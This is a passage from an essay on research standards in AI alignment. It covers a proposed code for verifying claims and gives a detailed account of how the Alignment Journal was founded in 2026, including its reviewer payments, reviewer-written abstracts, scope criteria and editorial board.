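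Navaie would let researchers keep dangerous or commercially sensitive material private if a committee with at least one outside expert approves and its members sign a public record of the decision. Navaie's model is the pharmaceutical industry, where companies publish trial protocols and side effects but not how they make a drug.

Navaie offers two small pieces of evidence that the field needs such a code. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, nine discussed their limitations properly, four reported worst-case or adversarial tests, and none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim. Ten papers is a very small sample, and even if one alignment paper in four had such a check, a random ten would include none about 6 per cent of the time.

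A more basic problem with the measure is that a new paper can hardly cite a replication of itself. Other teams usually repeat or extend a result only after reading it, as happened with the experiments on insecure code. Such a count would probably be close to zero in most sciences, so it can't show that alignment is worse than neighbouring fields.

The second piece of evidence is an audit of eight well-known papers, including some that introduced the standard methods of training on human feedback. Each paper could earn 0 to 2 points for each principle, and together the papers earned about a quarter of the points available. Navaie writes that independent verification and uncertainty accounting both scored near zero in every group of papers, but the published averages support this only for uncertainty accounting. Independent verification averaged about 0.6 across the eight papers, the same as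 transparency. Full reporting was the other principle that averaged zero. One person did most of the scoring, and a second scored three of the papers and agreed on 83 per cent of the marks. Navaie discloses these limits and describes the audit only as a test of whether people can use the scoring system.

The code also requires the most evidence for claims that a system or method is safe, which makes sense if false reassurance is worse than a false alarm. But the researchers who compared work on scheming with the ape experiments were worried about false alarms. Under the code, a paper reporting that a model had schemed would probably not need a hostile replication unless someone used it to justify a decision about policy or release. Douglas's argument applies here too, since how to divide the burden of proof between claims of safety and claims of scheming is itself a value judgement, and by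 Dung's standard the code should include an explicit statement of that.

Navaie expects few laboratories to adopt the code on their own, because it would slow them down relative to competitors that did not. Conferences could instead make parts of it a condition of acceptance, regulators could write it into their rules, and funders could reserve 5 to 10 per cent of their safety budgets for teams that try to refute prominent claims. Without such support, the extra work would favour rich companies over university groups, so Navaie also proposes free computing time for people who check others' results. No one yet knows whether papers that follow the code are more reliable. To find out, Navaie proposes that a conference, funder or laboratory apply the code to one group of projects and compare them with a group under the existing rules.

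## The founding of the Alignment Journal

In September 2026 the Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed journal for mostly theoretical work on alignment, began inviting selected authors to submit papers. Alignment researchers had argued for years about whether they needed one.

### Forum posts and refereed papers

Some researchers wanted the scrutiny and citations that refereed papers bring, while others preferred forum posts, which take less time and draw comments faster. The founders of the Alignment Forum, which officially launched in October 2018 according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*, preferred forums. The EA Forum quotes them as writing that two decades earlier they might have invested heavily in a conference or a journal, but that they now had a better option in the internet.

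*The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*, a proposal that forum members discussed in January 2021, gave "Logical Induction" as an example of work that is hard to place in established venues. A large conference such as NeurIPS would probably provide useful reviews, but those reviews were unlikely to address what alignment researchers cared about. Work that stayed on a preprint server or the forum often got no detailed feedback.

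Most of those who commented were doubtful. One warned that a separate journal could isolate the field further from mainstream AI and would do little for its authors' academic careers. Another pointed to an existing journal on artificial general intelligence, but some safety researchers assumed its papers were not worth reading, and others treated it as a last resort. A third thought a journal could certify quality only if it had prestige, and suggested waiting a year and a half to three years, by which time more professors at leading universities might support it. A physicist said the only useful thing referees had ever done for their papers was to find a typo in an equation. An even earlier proposal, *Idea*, had listed the objection that readers can usually judge an article's quality by reading it. That is true of specialists, but funders and researchers from other fields often can't judge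 quality this way.

*Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025) reports that some academics thought alignment researchers were sloppy, neglected earlier literature and were prone to hubris, while some alignment researchers thought academics were slow, preoccupied with credentials and unwilling to face the hard problems. The post finds substantial truth in many of these complaints.

### The shortage of suitable reviewers

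The journal's managing editors are Dan MacKinlay, a former research scientist at Australia's national information technology laboratory, and Jess Riedel, who works at NTT Research. In *An alignment journal coming soon* (2026), they argue that peer review of alignment research has gaps, partly because some kinds of work lack suitable reviewers. They want to publish work that needs more rigorous assessment than a blog post gets but that a machine learning conference is unlikely to accept, for instance because it doesn't improve a score on a standard benchmark.

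Conferences draw many of their reviewers from the people who submit papers, so a proof about how an agent can trust its successors may go to someone who trains image classifiers. Established journals can find a logician to check the proof, but their editors may not know why it matters to alignment researchers. Open Philanthropy had the same trouble evaluating MIRI's papers in 2016.

The diagnosis of a shortage is most convincing for work that belongs to no established subfield, such as logical induction. It doesn't apply to all theoretical work, since conference referees accepted the off-switch game and the theorems of Turner and colleagues.

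### The trial at the ILIAD conferences

Some of the people behind the journal had already tried to run a smaller publication, for papers from ILIAD, a series of conferences on mathematical approaches to alignment. About 120 people attended the first conference, in Berkeley in 2024. The organisers published nine papers from it, but this took more than eight months, and they thought it should take two at most. They had asked everyone who submitted a paper to review two others, which were assigned at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise.

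For the 2025 ODYSSEY conference, the organisers offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and $100 more for writing a summary for readers. With an average of two and a half reviews per paper at about $300 each, plus $100 for the summary, this came to about $850 a paper.

The trial provided little evidence on whether paying reviewers works. In April 2026 the Alignment Journal reported that the organisers had not yet paid the reviewers or asked what they thought of the scheme. First reports had arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer the authors after the conference. This may be because payment did not depend on the speed of these later replies, or because the conference deadline had passed. The organisers could not separate the two effects.

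Better evidence comes from a medical journal, where Cotton and colleagues offered some reviewers $250. According to the science blog NeuroDojo (2025), the offer raised the proportion who completed a review by about eight percentage points, and reviews arrived a day earlier on average. Review quality did not noticeably change, although editors had not graded about a third of the reviews. Cotton and colleagues calculated that a journal paying three reviewers for each of 1,000 submissions a year would spend $750,000.

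### Payment and attribution

The Alignment Journal intends to pay more than that, roughly $500 to $2,000 a review. Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues published the plans in *An Alignment Journal* (2026), and describe them as an experiment that they may change or abandon. One possible scale has four parts:

- $100 plus $20 a page, excluding appendices
- double that amount if the review is excellent
- $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline
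- $300 for writing the reviewer abstract

A reviewer would earn $600 for an ordinary review of a 20-page paper delivered a week early ($100 + 20 × $20 + $100). For an excellent review of the same paper delivered two weeks early, a reviewer who also wrote the reviewer abstract would earn $1,500 (2 × $500 + 2 × $100 + $300).

The founders consider it reasonable to spend an average of about $3,000 per paper on reviewing, which would add between 1.5 and 6 per cent to the $50,000 to $200,000 that a typical American research paper costs to produce. They also warn that reviewers may suspect favourable reports earn more, editors may be generous to friends, and other academics may see the scheme as a way for researchers to pocket charitable money. Most government employees can't accept payment, so the journal can't pay reviewers from UK AISI, though they could ask it to donate the money to a non-profit.

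Reviewers stay anonymous while they discuss a paper with its authors. If the editors accept the paper, they plan to publish the reviewers' names by default. Reviewers of a rejected paper remain anonymous, and the founders admit that a reviewer could still unfairly get a good paper rejected without anyone finding out.

Authors are not anonymous at any stage. Before they submit, they must post a preprint under their own names on one of five servers, including arXiv and PhilPapers. The founders think hiding an author's identity is hopeless when preprints are common and language models can help guess who wrote a paper. Without anonymity, referees may be kinder to famous authors, which philosophy journals try to prevent. But the public can read the work immediately, which removes much of the delay that forum writers complain about.

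The editors plan to publish a list of the papers under review and let any researcher volunteer to review them, as on a forum, but the editors decide which volunteers to accept. If a listed paper never appears in the journal, people will be able to infer that it was rejected or withdrawn.

### Abstracts written by reviewers

Each accepted paper will have two abstracts, one by its authors and one by a reviewer. The reviewer will summarise the paper, state its strengths and weaknesses, and relate it to earlier work, to help readers decide whether to read it.

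One example from ODYSSEY is "Communication & Trust", Abram Demski's submission on updateless decision theory (UDT). In the reviewer abstract, Daniel Alexander Herrmann writes that Demski's most significant contribution is probably a formal definition of a "fair" decision problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares had lacked. Demski also proves that, in certain fair problems, an agent that follows UDT and trusts itself to keep following it will never strictly prefer to rewrite itself.

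Herrmann then warns that the theorems rely on strong assumptions and that some readers may find the proofs anticlimactic. He adds that the framework suits UDT better than theories in which agents update on what they observe, so it is less useful for deciding between them. Readers who disagree with Demski learn from these comments where to look for problems. Readers of "Functional Decision Theory" learned what the referee thought only because Schwarz posted his report on his blog.

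Authors do not have to endorse the reviewer abstract, but they can withdraw their paper if they and the reviewer cannot agree on the wording. An editor who wants to keep a paper might therefore press a reviewer to soften a criticism. The ODYSSEY organisers had worried about conflict at this stage but found very little.

### The three criteria

The Alignment Journal announced its scope in September 2026. A paper should make a claim that would still be significant after "the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". Theorems, formal frameworks and precise conceptual arguments can qualify, as can failed attempts to formalise something if the author can explain why they failed. Experiments are welcome when they test such a claim.

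*Correctness* requires sound proofs, arguments and methods. Authors must also state caveats as prominently as their seriousness demands, if necessary in the abstract.

*Insight* requires a paper to advance the principled understanding of intelligent systems. A higher benchmark score is generally not enough. The work does not have to be strictly new, so a paper that brings together existing results can qualify.

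*Value* requires a paper to be "the most valuable thing to read now for at least some alignment researchers". The editors don't think a paper qualifies just because someone might find it useful one day.

One of Schwarz's four standards was that authors place their work in the existing literature. The criteria do not require this separately, though the reviewer abstract should cover it. Editors will reject some kinds of paper without sending them to reviewers.

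| Rejected without review | What would make it eligible |
|---|---|
| Reports of what researchers found inside a model | A formal claim about what such findings can establish |
| Tests of what models can do or tend to do | A theoretical or conceptual advance |
| Benchmarks and datasets | No exception stated |
| Training techniques judged mainly by performance | A principled basis |
| Attacks on models and defences against them | Engagement with theory |
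| Research agendas and position essays | A strong technical or conceptual contribution |
| Surveys | Deep synthesis |

### Two invented submissions

Suppose a paper introduces 5,000 questions that test whether chatbots admit their mistakes. It tests twelve models and reports that a new training method raises the average score from 61 to 74 per cent. The results may be correct and easy to reproduce, but the paper makes no claim beyond those models and questions. The editors would reject it without review. It might do well in AAAI's alignment track, which has accepted many papers on benchmarks.

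The paper would have a better chance if it argued for something general. For example, it might identify conditions under which rewarding a system for admitting mistakes also teaches it to confess to mistakes it hasn't made, and then use the questions to test this prediction.

Now suppose a second paper proves that testing alone cannot show that a system is safe. The system can receive N different requests, and a tester who cannot look inside it follows a fixed procedure to try k of them, where k is less than N. According to the theorem, if she would approve a perfectly safe system, she would also approve some unsafe one. The proof changes the safe system's response to one request she does not try, making that response harmful. She gets the same answers as before, so she approves the altered system too. If she instead chose 10,000 of a million possible requests at random, she would have only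 a 1 per cent chance of finding the harmful response.

The theorem is correct and refers to no particular model, so it would probably reach reviewers. But they could reasonably reject it for lack of insight and value, since software engineers have long known that a limited number of tests can miss a fault. A stronger paper might assume that the tester can read the system's code, and establish which restrictions on the system's design would make a guarantee possible. Engineers could use that result, but reviewers might disagree about how much it matters. The decision can therefore depend, even for a theorem, on the kind of judgement over which Soares and MIRI's reviewers disagreed.

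The rules on earlier publication could also exclude some of the work that people wanted a journal for. Authors can submit a longer version of a conference paper only if it adds something substantial, and adding the proofs left out of the original is not enough. To submit the full version of "Logical Induction", for example, Garrabrant and colleagues would have to convince reviewers that it adds more than the proofs they left out of their 2017 conference paper.

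### The editors, advisers and funders

Eight senior editors have authority over all scholarly decisions, including whom to add to or remove from their board. They decide policy by consensus and hear appeals, but usually recruit another editor to handle each paper. MacKinlay and Riedel run operations and defer to the senior editors on scholarly matters. Seven advisers give general guidance but don't decide on papers. An adviser can also agree to hear complaints against the editors. The people announced in September include the following:

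| Name | Role | Field | Employer or organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Senior editor | Computer science | MIT |
| Vanessa Kosoy | Senior editor | Mathematical learning theory | ALTER and CORAL |
| Daniel Murfet | Senior editor | Mathematics | Timaeus |
| Tim Rudner | Senior editor | Statistics and machine learning | University of Toronto and Vijil |
| Andrew Saxe | Senior editor | Theoretical neuroscience and machine learning | University College London |
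| Benjamin Van Roy | Senior editor | Reinforcement learning | Stanford and Google DeepMind |
| Paul Christiano | Adviser | Alignment | Alignment Research Center (founder) |
| Vince Conitzer | Adviser | Computer science and game theory | Carnegie Mellon |
| Geoffrey Irving | Adviser | Alignment and machine learning | Resolution, a non-profit |
| Jacob Tsimerman | Adviser | Mathematics | OpenAI and University of Toronto |

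The first announcement had also named Marcus Hutter and Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas at Austin as advisers.

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, is paying for the journal's first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund provides additional money, and NTT Research, where Riedel is a senior research scientist, provides in-kind support. The journal is legally part of Principles of Intelligence, the organisation behind ILIAD and a research fellowship, though the founders expect it to become an independent non-profit.

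When a commenter asked about possible funding from AI companies, a team member replied that the risk of bias would probably outweigh the benefit. The team would consider donations from the companies' current or former employees. Several editors and advisers work for such companies, and in April the founders had not yet settled a conflict-of-interest policy.

### Outside scrutiny or self-certification

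Researchers outside alignment have criticised the field as insular, and a dedicated journal could reduce or worsen the problem. It could help because its founders want to recruit many reviewers from neighbouring disciplines, and some of its editors and advisers built their reputations in other fields. Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in 2026 for work in arithmetic geometry, and Saxe studies how brains and neural networks learn. The reputations of such editors and advisers could suffer if the journal publishes bad mathematics.

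Many of the people involved in the journal have worked on alignment for years, and most of the money comes from funders who already support the subject. MacKinlay and Riedel say that whether they continue will depend on the research community's feedback and the editors' own assessment. They promise to publish turnaround times, reviewers' workloads and authors' satisfaction, but these measures would not show whether outsiders trust the papers. One reader of the first announcement thought it assumed the worldview of the LessWrong community, citing phrases such as "counterfactually positive impact". A founder replied that this was "just how we tend to talk" and promised more conventional language.

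The worry about self-certification applies more to value than to correctness. A logician with no interest in AI can find a mistake in a proof, and the journal may bring in more such reviewers than a forum does. But value depends on what alignment researchers want to read, so an outsider who thinks the whole question is misguided has little basis for rejecting a paper. Specialist journals in other fields also judge importance by their readers' interests, but those readers can usually assume that other academics accept their subject, which alignment researchers can't yet do.

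The journal's scope also limits outside scrutiny. The editors say they are currently unlikely to review work on cognitive science, human-AI interaction, security engineering, or the ethics, governance and social effects of AI, though they may later. This excludes much of the research that Voudouris and colleagues called for at their workshop, although the founders thank Voudouris for his feedback. It also excludes most AI ethics researchers, so the journal will do little to close the gap that Roytburg and Miller measured.

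The founders limit the journal's scope mainly because they can review a subject well only if they have a good editor for it. When a commenter asked about speculative philosophy, a member of the team also said that even a slight impression of softness could hurt a new technical journal. By September the scope had expanded to include decision theory and moral philosophy. The team had no plans at first to publish replications of experiments, although the journal invites refutations of published results.

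After the first announcement, the team expected to take its first submissions in April 2026 at the earliest, and hoped to eventually publish papers about a month after receiving them. In September it was still accepting papers only by invitation, but planned to open submissions to everyone in October. As of 7 October, it appears not to have announced that submissions are open or published any papers.
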